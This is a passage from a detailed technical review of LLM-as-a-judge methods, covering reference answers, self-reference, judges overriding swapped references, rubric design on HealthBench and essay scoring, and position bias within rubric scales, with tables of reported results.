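A reference answer written by a model can be wrong on the same questions that the judge gets wrong. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) studied this with 1,200 model answers that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. Some of the questions come from BFF-Bench, a new finance dataset, including one that asks for a comparison of the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership in another company.

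According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the paper, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. References written by people greatly improved the judges' agreement with the human labels and reduced self-preference. Both effects are expected, because a judge that can't answer a finance question can't write a useful reference for it either, and an outside reference gives it a standard other than its own style and beliefs.

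Shi and colleagues tested a less laborious option, in which an expert corrects a model's references instead of writing new ones. They picked 23 adversarial LLMBar pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged when using its own reference. One of the researchers revised those 23 references after reading only the instruction, without seeing the two answers or the correct label, so they could not steer the reference towards the right answer.

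The revisions raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.8 to 1.9 points. On 319 pairs, that is about six more correct verdicts for each judge, a large effect for 23 revised references. But the references were chosen because a judge had failed with them, so revising 23 at random would probably help less. The improvement for GPT-4o is less certain. Its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, but the paper elsewhere reports 88.9% for what appears to be the same test without the revisions.

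### The judge's own answer as the reference

If no expert or stronger model is available, the judge can write the reference itself, as GPT-4 did for MT-Bench. Lin and colleagues studied when this helps by having eleven judges, from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B, mark answers from three other models as correct or incorrect.

In the baseline, the judge solved each question step by step with the answer it was judging already in the prompt. These judges were too lenient. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, they marked 11 to 22 percentage points more answers as correct than were correct. In the self-reference condition, the prompt also included the judge's own earlier answer to the question as the reference.

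Self-reference made judges much better at catching wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. On MMLU Pro, their F1 score for detecting these wrong answers (1 is perfect) rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. On questions they had answered incorrectly, they did worse than without self-reference, because they compared every answer with their own incorrect one.

Whether the method helps overall therefore depends on how often the judge's own answers are right. Suppose the verdicts have the following accuracy:

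| The judge's own answer | Without a reference (%) | With its own answer as reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 95 |
| Wrong | 55 | 40 |

A judge that answers 70% of the questions correctly then improves from 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 55 = 72.5% to 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 40 = 78.5%. If it answers only 30% correctly, its accuracy falls from 62.5% to 56.5%. At 50%, the gain and the loss cancel. In general,

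break-even point = loss / (gain + loss)

where the gain is the improvement on questions the judge answers correctly (here 15 points) and the loss is the decline on the others (also 15). If the loss were 30 points, the judge would need to answer two thirds of the questions correctly before self-reference helped.

On MMLU Pro, Lin and colleagues found a break-even point near 50%, but they expect it to differ between datasets. Self-reference also makes it easier to choose a judge, because developers can test candidates on the questions themselves. Without self-reference, a judge's ability to answer a question was only weakly correlated with its ability to grade other answers to it. Self-reference raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average.

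Even above the break-even point, the remaining errors are systematic. If the judge answers C to a question whose correct answer is B, it will tend to reject models that answer B and accept those that answer C. Models with similar training may share more of these mistakes, in which case self-reference would replace a general leniency with a preference for models that resemble the judge. Lin and colleagues did not measure this.

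The benefit is smaller for open-ended instructions. In tests by Shi and colleagues, self-written references raised the average accuracy of the eleven open judges from 72.3% to 73.3%. The gain came mainly from the adversarial LLMBar pairs, where accuracy rose by 5.0 points. On MT-Bench, accuracy fell by 1.1 points. GPT-4o's average accuracy fell from 86.9% to 86.3%.

### When the judge overrides the reference

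A correct reference only helps if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by giving 13 judges references that contradicted what the judges believed. They used about 3,450 factual questions from four datasets and proceeded as follows:

1. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. In a random swap, the replacement was the answer to another question, of the same type (a person for a person, a number for a number). In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that fitted the question.
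2. GPT-4o wrote two one-sentence answers to each question, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement.
3. The judge graded both answers, first against the original reference and then against the replacement.

The judge's task was to check whether an answer agreed with the reference. A judge that did this would accept whichever answer matched and reject the other, even if it would otherwise have judged the reference wrong.

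On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers correctly with the original references but only 49.8% after random swaps. After the swaps, it rejected 86.0% of the answers that matched the replacement and 85.5% of those that matched the original, so the score near 50% didn't come from guessing. GPT-4o apparently accepted an answer only if the answer agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge, which was impossible once the two conflicted. Qwen 2.5 72B scored even lower, at 35.1%, because it usually relied on its own knowledge alone, accepting 77% of the answers that were true but contradicted the replacement.

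In one example, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the replacement reference is the actor Bing Russell. The answer under review is also Bing Russell, so it should pass. The judge reasons that the reference is incorrect, that the answer repeats the error and that the right answer is Shere Khan. It then marks the answer as incorrect.

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when they swapped the references, averaged over the four datasets.

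| Prompt | Loss after random swaps | Loss after plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Instruction to rely only on the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several runs | 41.1 | 5.7 |

None of the changes solved the problem. The explicit instruction helped most with random swaps, but GPT-4o still lost 24 points. Reasoning reduced the loss from plausible swaps but slightly increased the loss from absurd ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the model overrode the reference with its own knowledge.

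They call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but their results for newer models suggest otherwise. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. On SciQ with random swaps, the standard version of Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the version that reasons at length before answering lost 13.8. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost at least 40 points in both versions. The weakness is thus serious for older and smaller judges, which developers often choose to save money, but much less so for at least one strong model.

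The random swaps also exaggerate the practical risk, because real answer keys rarely contain errors as obvious as naming an actor as Mowgli's enemy. When a key does, it might even be useful for the judge to override it. A more realistic conflict is a fact that has changed since the judge was trained. On FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change, judges followed swapped references most often for fast-changing facts, probably because they had no strong prior answers to those questions.

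Lee and colleagues also found that when a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, the judge was about as accurate with that reference as with one that matched its own answer. This is close to everyday use, where a correct reference contradicts a judge's wrong answer, and the judges seem to have followed the reference. The main danger is with facts about which judges are highly confident, which matters for benchmarks that deliberately use invented or altered facts.

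### When the judge follows the reference too closely

The opposite failure occurs when a judge treats one good answer as the only good answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for factual errors in 310 news summaries from the FRANK dataset. People have labelled each sentence of these summaries as correct or not, and every article also has a human-written reference summary. They varied what the judge saw besides the summary it was checking.

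| Also shown to the judge | Wrong sentences flagged (%) | Correct sentences flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 | 80 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95 | 85 | 0.552 |
| News article | 84 | 31 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93 | 70 | 0.618 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it does not flag. A judge that flags at random scores 0.5. Giving the judge only the reference summary worked no better than giving it nothing. When the judge also had the article, adding the reference raised the share of correct sentences that the judge wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%.

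For example, an article might report that a factory fire injured three workers, closed a road and began in a storage room. The reference summary might mention the injuries and the road, while a second summary mentions the injuries and the storage room. Both summaries are accurate, but a judge that checks the second against the reference would find no support for the storage room and report an error.

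It is less obvious why the reference did harm even when the judge could check the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on comparing the two short summaries because that is easier than searching the article for the relevant passage. They did not test this explanation directly.

The result held up in two repeat runs, but it comes from one judge and one dataset. The judge read each summary three times, and a complaint in any reading counted as a flag, so a single reading would probably produce fewer false alarms in every row. The comparison between rows is more reliable because the procedure was the same throughout.

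Giving the judge a score goes further than giving it a reference answer, because the score suggests the verdict itself. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had three language models review 98 health research papers and rate them from 1 to 4. Two to four specialists had already rated each paper. The models' ratings matched the specialists' rounded average more often when the prompt included that average than when it didn't, by 6 to 20 percentage points across all seven combinations of model and prompt.

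The supplied score had a limited effect on the models' ratings. Preiss and Yang also supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn, whatever the paper's real rating, and the final rating matched the supplied one in 32% of cases. A model that ignored the supplied score would still match it 25% of the time, because one of the four scores would equal its rating. The effect was nevertheless enough to correct 69 of 150 ratings that had been too high or too low in the main test.

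The written reviews changed along with the ratings. When a rating rose to the specialists' level, the review mentioned more strengths and fewer weaknesses. When a rating fell to that level, the review praised the paper's novelty less. But for papers the models had first overrated, the reviews covered on average only about a quarter of the specialists' criticisms when the rating was corrected, and a fifth when it was not. A supplied score can therefore make a rating more accurate, and change the justification to match, without making the judge notice the paper's actual problems. Outside an experiment, the supplied score would also be an estimate, and a wrong estimate could make a correct rating less accurate.

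### One correct answer or many

These failures suggest that a reference should help when a question has one checkable answer, because every correct answer must agree with it. When a question has many good answers, a reference is likely to make the judge reject some of them.

Kumar and colleagues tested the first half of the rule on 500 questions from HaluEval, each with one correct and one false answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and an answer, 0.852 with an added passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead of the passage. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to accept. A fairer comparison is the share of false answers the judge caught, which was 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the passage. On Lee and colleagues' factual questions, GPT-5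 graded at least 97.6% of answers correctly when given the original reference.

For the second half of the rule, we can compare Shi and colleagues' results across five kinds of data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o's references added with each set of prompts.

| Pairs | LLMBar prompts | HREF prompts | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | +4.6 | +8.3 | +7.1 |
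| LLMBar, natural | +2.4 | +1.2 | +3.4 |
| HREF | +0.8 | +1.9 | +7.3 |
| InstruSum | +0.5 | 0.0 | +3.5 |
| MT-Bench | −0.1 | 0.0 | +5.8 |

With the two older sets of prompts, references helped on LLMBar, where one answer is objectively better, and made almost no difference on InstruSum and MT-Bench, where good answers can vary widely. This fits the rule. RefEval gained 5.8 points on MT-Bench, an apparent exception, but from an unusually weak baseline of 70.9%. With a reference it reached 76.7%, about the same as the 76.5% that the HREF prompt reached without one.

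The gain of 3.5 points on InstruSum is harder to dismiss, because it is also a gain over the best of the three prompts without a reference. It seems to conflict with the harm that Kumar and colleagues found in news summaries, but the difference may be due to the task. A judge that looks for errors sentence by sentence can wrongly flag any fact that the reference omits. When a judge instead compares two summaries against the same reference, an omission often counts against both and leaves the winner unchanged. This explanation is untested, and it would fail if one of the two summaries selected the same facts as the reference.

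The five datasets also provide little evidence about the most open-ended requests. Shi and colleagues left out HREF's brainstorming and open question-answering tasks, partly because judgments of them are more subjective. A single reference should do the most harm on these tasks. Their training experiment does include some requests of this kind. Training on verdicts made with a reference clearly improved both models on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, the improvement was still considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen.

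When many answers are acceptable but all must fit the same facts, it is better to give the judge those facts than a reference answer. In the news summaries, the article alone gave the best results. The judge may not need the whole source. In another test, Kumar and colleagues used answers that a model had written from retrieved documents, and showed the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim. These sentences made up 11% of the text, but the judge still found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw everything. It raised slightly more false alarms, 3.7 per error-free answer instead of 3.4.

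## What rubrics specify and what they improve

A reference answer gives the judge one good answer to compare with, while a rubric describes what any good answer should contain, so good answers can differ. Researchers use "rubric" to mean several things, and they report different benefits. A rubric may make verdicts agree more with people's, make judges agree more with each other, or only make verdicts easier to inspect. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for checking rubrics, therefore measures a rubric's form, reliability and fit with human preferences separately.

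### One answer graded three ways

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. Their survey sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment: one overall verdict, several separately scored qualities, or a series of yes-or-no questions. It also matters whether the criteria apply to every question or were written for just one. Three kinds are common:

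- A general list names qualities such as accuracy and clarity.
- A score-level rubric describes in words what each score means.
- A criteria list breaks the judgment into separate requirements, often written for a single question.

A question from HealthBench, a medical benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, shows the difference. A woman in labour at a small rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Suppose a model tells her the staff will arrange an urgent transfer, urges her to organise transport with them, lists warning signs and stresses that time is critical. It also suggests inhaling steam from boiled eucalyptus if she develops a fever.

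A prompt with a general list might name HealthBench's five qualities: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The judge then has to decide how much the eucalyptus matters. One judge might give the answer 8 out of 10 and another 5, and both scores could be defensible.

A score-level rubric narrows the judge's choice of score by describing what earns each one. If it defines a 3 out of 5 as "recommends transfer but leaves out what to do while waiting, or includes an unproven treatment", an answer that fits that description gets a 3.

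*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces the 14 criteria that physicians wrote for this question. The table shortens them and groups similar ones.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff will arrange an urgent transfer | 10 | yes |
| Organise transport with the staff | 10 | yes |
| Names serious warning signs | 9 | yes |
| Stresses that time is critical | 9 | yes |
| Takes limited resources into account and says where to seek help | 8 | yes |
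| Explains the common complications | 8 | no |
| What to do in prolonged labour, cord prolapse and heavy bleeding (three items) | 7 each | no |
| Recommends unverified treatments such as herbal steam | −10 | yes |
| Four other errors, such as not advising her to call for help | −10 each | no |

The judge checks each item separately, and a program adds the points of every item that is met, including the negative ones. It then divides by the highest possible total:

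score = (10 + 10 + 9 + 9 + 8 − 10) / 75 = 36 / 75 = 0.48

Without the eucalyptus, the score would be 46 / 75, or 0.61. A model's benchmark score is its average score over all conversations, limited to between 0 and 1.

The arithmetic is transparent, but the points can still be badly distributed. An answer that never mentions getting help or a transfer fails to earn two 10-point items and also loses 10 points for the omission, so much the same fault counts against it three times. Two other items conflict. One awards 7 points for saying that walking, drinking and light pressure may help in prolonged labour, while the other deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Such problems are easier to find in a written list than when a judge weighs everything without listing its criteria.

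### Whether a free verdict follows the criteria

Many prompts list criteria but leave the overall verdict to the judge. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such verdicts follow from the criteria, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. In a single response, each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count, and gave an overall verdict.

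Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict the verdict from the judge's own five scores:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. The table shows how much of the variance in the verdicts the better version did not explain.

| Judge | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2 | – |
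| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5 | 70.8 |

Some of this unexplained variance may be legitimate, because the formula uses the same weights for every question while the prompt tells the judge to adapt them. Suppose a judge decides purely on correctness for half of the questions and purely on style for the other half. If the correctness and style scores are unrelated, the formula explains only 50% of the variance, even though the judge always follows a stated criterion.

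This defence is weaker if the scores rise and fall together, which they seem to do. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. If individual verdicts are that highly correlated, changing the weights would leave only about 3.5% unexplained in the same example. Formatting errors probably contribute as well, because the researchers recorded unreadable verdicts as "no preference". All the judges are older models, and newer ones may follow their criteria more closely.

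The high correlations are also a problem because a judge may form an overall impression first and then give all five criteria similar scores. In that case, the scores would explain the verdict well without having caused it. Conciseness stayed distinct from the other criteria, but the judges largely ignored it in their verdicts.

The study doesn't compare the verdicts with human ones, so a verdict that departs from the criteria could still be right. In practice, a judge's criterion scores may not show why it preferred an answer.

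If a program adds up the criterion scores, the total will match them, but the judge can still score individual criteria wrongly. Han and Kim (2026) report an example in *Agreement Without Alignment*, where they tested a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a test answer consisted of follow-up questions and therefore failed, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Rewording such a criterion as "asks unnecessary questions" and giving it negative points would avoid the double negative.

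### Agreement with physicians on HealthBench

Two projects from 2023 helped establish finer rubrics. Prometheus is a judge model trained to apply a score-level rubric supplied by the user. FLASK scores an answer separately on each of a set of skills. According to Dhole, these scores agreed better with human judgments than a single coarse score did. Because Prometheus is a newly trained judge, its results can't show how a rubric affects an existing judge.

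For HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. To check the grader, physicians also marked whether model answers met 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians.

The benchmark's grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader must do well on both. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, but a grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.435. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other, but the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1's individual verdicts are therefore often open to dispute, as another physician's would be.

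Rewording the criteria may not reduce this disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Adding the missing facts to a test case could help more than rewriting its criteria, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing also explain only about 3% of the variation.

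Newer judges have not clearly done better than GPT-4.1. Han and Kim used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly with little or no reasoning. On 654 HealthBench verdicts where a majority of physicians agreed, the models' majority vote reached a macro F1 of 0.681. GPT-4.1 was scored on a different sample, so the small gap between the two scores is weak evidence of a real difference.

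### Judging with and without the rubric

HealthBench measures how well a judge applies a rubric, but not whether the rubric improved the judge's grading. Testing that requires having the same judge grade the same answers without the rubric.

In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how each part of a judge's prompt affects its agreement with human raters on creative and professional writing. Thirty-six people with a background in writing rated model-written texts from four tasks. The researchers then had GPT-5.2 score pairs of these texts, removing one part of its prompt at a time, and counted how often it preferred the same text as the human raters.

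| Prompt | Fill a gap (%) | Expand an outline (%) | Edit a draft (%) | Write from scratch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Without the rubric | 76 | 78 | 74 | 72 |
| Without the list of traits | 78 | 82 | 78 | 76 |
| Without the reference text | 72 | 64 | 64 | 56 |

Removing the rubric lowered agreement with people by 14.5 percentage points on average, a drop too large to be chance. Every task's figure is an even number, which suggests 50 pairs per task. That is too few to compare the tasks with each other.

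The size of the improvement is less certain, because removing part of a prompt can do more harm than never having included it. The result for the reference text makes this more likely. Without the reference, GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 56% of the texts written from scratch, barely better than guessing. References helped little on open-ended tasks in most of the tests in the previous section, so the shortened prompt may have had other problems, perhaps leading GPT-5.2 to give many texts the same score.

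A more detailed prompt can also change a judge's verdicts without making them more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely affected their accuracy. A stricter judge with the same accuracy accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more correct ones, so a developer who checks only the wrong answers would see a large improvement.

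### Tying scores to evidence in the text

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes RULERS, a three-stage method that supplements a rubric with quotations from the text and an adjustment to human scores.

1. A model turns the human rubric into a checklist of 20 items. A program saves the checklist and uses it unchanged for every text.
2. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites evidence. The program checks whether each quotation appears in the cited sentence or paragraph.
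3. The program combines the marks into scores for traits such as organisation and language. It then converts these into a final score, using a formula fitted to 200 texts that people have graded.

In one example, a student argues for joining a programme that shipped aid overseas after the Second World War. The judge gives half credit for grammar and spelling and quotes a phrase containing the misspelling "oppurtunity". The four trait scores are 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the formula converts them into a 4, the same as the human grader's score.

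Hong and colleagues tested the method on two sets of student essays, a set of summaries and a set of texts generated from structured data. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. For the middle column, they applied the adjustment from stage 3 to scores from an ordinary rubric prompt.

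| Data | Ordinary rubric prompt | With adjustment | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| DREsS, essays by English learners | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| SummHF, summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| WebNLG, texts from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

RULERS agreed most closely with people on all four datasets, but the adjustment alone accounts for about a third of the gain on the essays and more than half on the other two sets. The adjustment also needs enough human scores. With 100 graded summaries instead of 200, RULERS reached 0.339, less than the 0.374 of the ordinary prompt with the same adjustment.

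Part of the remaining difference may come from essay length rather than better use of the rubric. In the student example, the formula receives the length of the essay along with the trait scores, while the ordinary prompt's adjustment uses only its final score. If human graders tend to give longer essays higher marks, RULERS can learn this pattern and agree with the graders more closely without judging the writing any better. Giving both methods the essay length would show how much this matters.

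The quotations contribute little to agreement. Removing them lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.05, about the size of the uncertainty in these results. They mainly make the marking easier to inspect, because a teacher can look up the sentence behind a mark. The program checks only that the student wrote the quoted words, not that they justify the mark.

### Criteria written by experts and by models

Writing a separate list of criteria for every question takes experts a lot of time, so it should bring a clear benefit over a general rubric. Dhole compared four conditions on HealthBench: no rubric, the five general qualities, 37 criteria shared by many questions, and the physicians' list for each question. Qwen judges were tested on whether they preferred a physician's answer to a bad one, and they did best with the question-specific lists. Broad criteria often produced ties because both answers met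 them. A direct comparison in a later section also found only a small effect from a generic five-criterion rubric.

However, the test favours lists written for a specific question. To create the bad answers, Dhole had a model follow criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. Such answers are almost bound to miss the point of the question, which is easy to detect with a list written for it. Real answers usually address the right question and differ in smaller ways.

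Dhole also had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, write the lists. A judge scored the same physician-written answers with these lists and with the physicians' own lists. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 when Qwen was given only the question. It rose to 0.466 when Qwen was also given lists from random other questions as examples, and to 0.545 when the examples came from similar questions, a method called RubricRAG.

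The lists Qwen wrote without examples have a serious fault. Answers averaged −0.035 with Qwen's criteria, compared with 0.366 with the physicians'. Qwen's list for the woman in labour suggests why. Five of its ten items describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency, but carry negative points, so an answer that does everything right meets all ten and scores 17 − 17 = 0. RubricRAG's list for the same question has only one such item, which deducts 10 points for avoiding unsafe treatments, so a perfect answer would score 47 out of 57. Checking whether an ideal answer gets full marks would catch this error.

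Stronger models can do much better when they adapt criteria written by experts. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised HealthBench criteria for Japan, where emergency numbers, medicines and insurance differ. Specialists accepted 80.7% of its proposals, kept a plain translation for 14.5% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Seeing the draft may have made the specialists more willing to accept it, but two other physicians who did not know where each criterion came from approved 93.6% of the resulting criteria without changes.

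Revising the criteria changed individual verdicts more than it changed rankings. Hisada and colleagues scored 18 models with the revised list and with a machine translation, and the two rankings were similar (a rank correlation of 0.817). But on criteria whose text had changed, 17.7% of verdicts differed, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the grading with the same text. Rankings can therefore stay stable even when some criteria reward the wrong advice.

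Even experts can only list the errors they think of. If the answer to the woman in labour recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, none of the 14 criteria would clearly penalise it. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) examines such gaps by inserting errors into answers to medical questions. One remedy is to add a general item for any serious error, although the judge would then have to recognise the error without a specific criterion to guide it.

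### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Disagreement between judges can help locate unclear criteria. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of clinical reasoning, five judges disagreed noticeably on 16% of the criteria. The most disputed criteria were those that experts had separately identified as too vague. It seems natural to clarify these criteria until the judges agree.

Han and Kim tested this on SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries. They split each rubric into smaller criteria and found the ones their five judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote these criteria without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

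| Rubric | Agreement between judges (α) | Agreement with experts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Krippendorff's α measures agreement among several judges, corrected for chance, and Kendall's τ measures how closely the ranking by the judges' average scores matches the ranking by the experts' scores. Rewriting the disputed criteria led to clearly higher agreement among the judges but had no detectable effect on their agreement with the experts. The judges agreed slightly better with the experts when other criteria were rewritten instead, but this difference could be due to chance. Neither kind of agreement clearly improved on HealthBench or a set of rated dialogues.

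The likely reason is that an unclear criterion can be read in several ways. Suppose a rubric asks whether a summary is "relevant". One judge checks that it covers the main events, and another checks that it leaves out minor ones. Rewriting the criterion can make both judges check for the main events, but if the experts cared more about minor details, the judges now agree on the wrong standard. Three of the five judges also came from the same model family as the editor, which may have helped them interpret the editor's wording the same way.

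Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using the original instructions or a small set of human labels to choose the right reading. The same labels can show how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer on each criterion. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting these error rates with every judge, because general reliability statistics depend on the answers being scored as well as on the judge.

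## Biases that rubrics introduce

A score-level rubric describes each score, and the judge picks the description that best fits the answer, as in a multiple-choice question. The order of the descriptions can therefore cause position bias even when the prompt contains only one answer. Scores can also depend on the numbers used for the scale and on the other criteria in the prompt. A fault that no criterion covers may not affect the score.

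### Position bias within the scale

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models as judges on 2,816 items from four datasets: MT-Bench, Vicuna-Bench (another set of 80 chatbot questions), SummEval and HANNA (short stories with human ratings).

Counting how often a judge picks the last option would not reveal a position bias. On most scales the last option is a 5, and a judge might pick it often because the answers are good. Xu and colleagues therefore used balanced permutation, which moves every score through every place. For a five-point scale, this takes ten orders:

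- 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123, 51234
- 54321, 43215, 32154, 21543, 15432

Each description stays attached to its score, and across the ten orders each score appears exactly twice in each position. If a summary deserves a 4, a judge that responds only to the descriptions picks the 4 in all ten orders, so it picks each position twice. The same is true of any other score, so an unbiased judge picks each position 20% of the time, however good or bad the texts are.

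| Judge | SummEval, first place (%) | SummEval, last place (%) | HANNA, first place (%) | HANNA, last place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8 | 16.8 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4 | 22.9 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6 | 24.3 | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5 | 31.4 | 13.9 | 29.3 |

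The direction of the bias depends on the model. GPT-OSS-20B preferred the first option on all four datasets and Gemma-3-27B preferred the last, while GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. This is position bias applied to rubric options, and it is easy to mistake for leniency or strictness. Gemma's preference for the last option looks like leniency on a scale listed from 1 to 5, but would look like strictness if the scale ran from 5 to 1.

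Rewording the prompt did little to reduce the bias. Telling the judges to ignore the order reduced it by 1%, and asking them to check the options step by step reduced it by 8%. Writing the descriptions as running prose instead of a list increased it by 21%. The most effective of the five changes, giving the judge a worked reference point at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by 34%.

The number of options also affects the bias. Xu and colleagues tried scales with two, three, five and nine points, and for five of the six judges the bias was smallest with three or five points. With two options, Gemma-3-27B's bias was equivalent to picking the option in the same place about 59% of the time. A middling text may fit neither of two extreme descriptions, which would make the judge more likely to choose by position.

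### Averaging over several orders

The remedy extends order swapping from two answers to five descriptions:

1. Write the scale in one of the ten orders.
2. Have the judge score the answer in a fresh call.
3. Repeat this for the other nine orders.
4. Average the ten scores.

Xu and colleagues tested whether this brings scores closer to human ones by comparing three methods that each take ten calls: the ten balanced orders, ten random orders, and the usual order repeated ten times. They ran all six judges on SummEval and HANNA, giving 12 judge-dataset pairs.

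Balanced orders gave a clearly higher correlation with human ratings than the usual order in 8 of the 12 cases, and a clearly lower correlation in none. The gains were largest for judges with a strong bias. GPT-OSS-20B gained 0.083 on SummEval and 0.075 on HANNA, while GPT-OSS-120B gained about 0.02 on each. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, with differences of at most 0.015. Ten calls are also more than necessary, since three orders gave about 70% of the gain and five gave 87%.

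Some of the gain probably comes from averaging, which breaks ties between answers, rather than from correcting for position. The judges ran at temperature 0, so repeating the same prompt mostly returns the same whole number, while averaging over different orders can give fractional scores such as 3.6 or 4.2. Probability-weighted scores break ties in the same way. A uniform preference for high scores would not lower the correlation, because adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. Repeating the usual order at a higher temperature would be a better control.

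The order of the scale can also change which answer wins. On three of the datasets, each prompt had four competing answers, and switching from the usual order to the balanced average changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. The range was 21% to 38% even for GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no position bias, so much of the change must come from noise and ties. If two answers both score a 4 in the usual order, a tiny difference in their averages is enough to pick a new winner. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the new winners were better.

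### Score labels and scored references

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, varied more parts of the scale. It reversed or shuffled the list of descriptions, and replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals. The table shows how many scores changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with a separate rubric for each question.

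| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 (%) | Random order (%) | Letters E to A (%) | Roman numerals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 |

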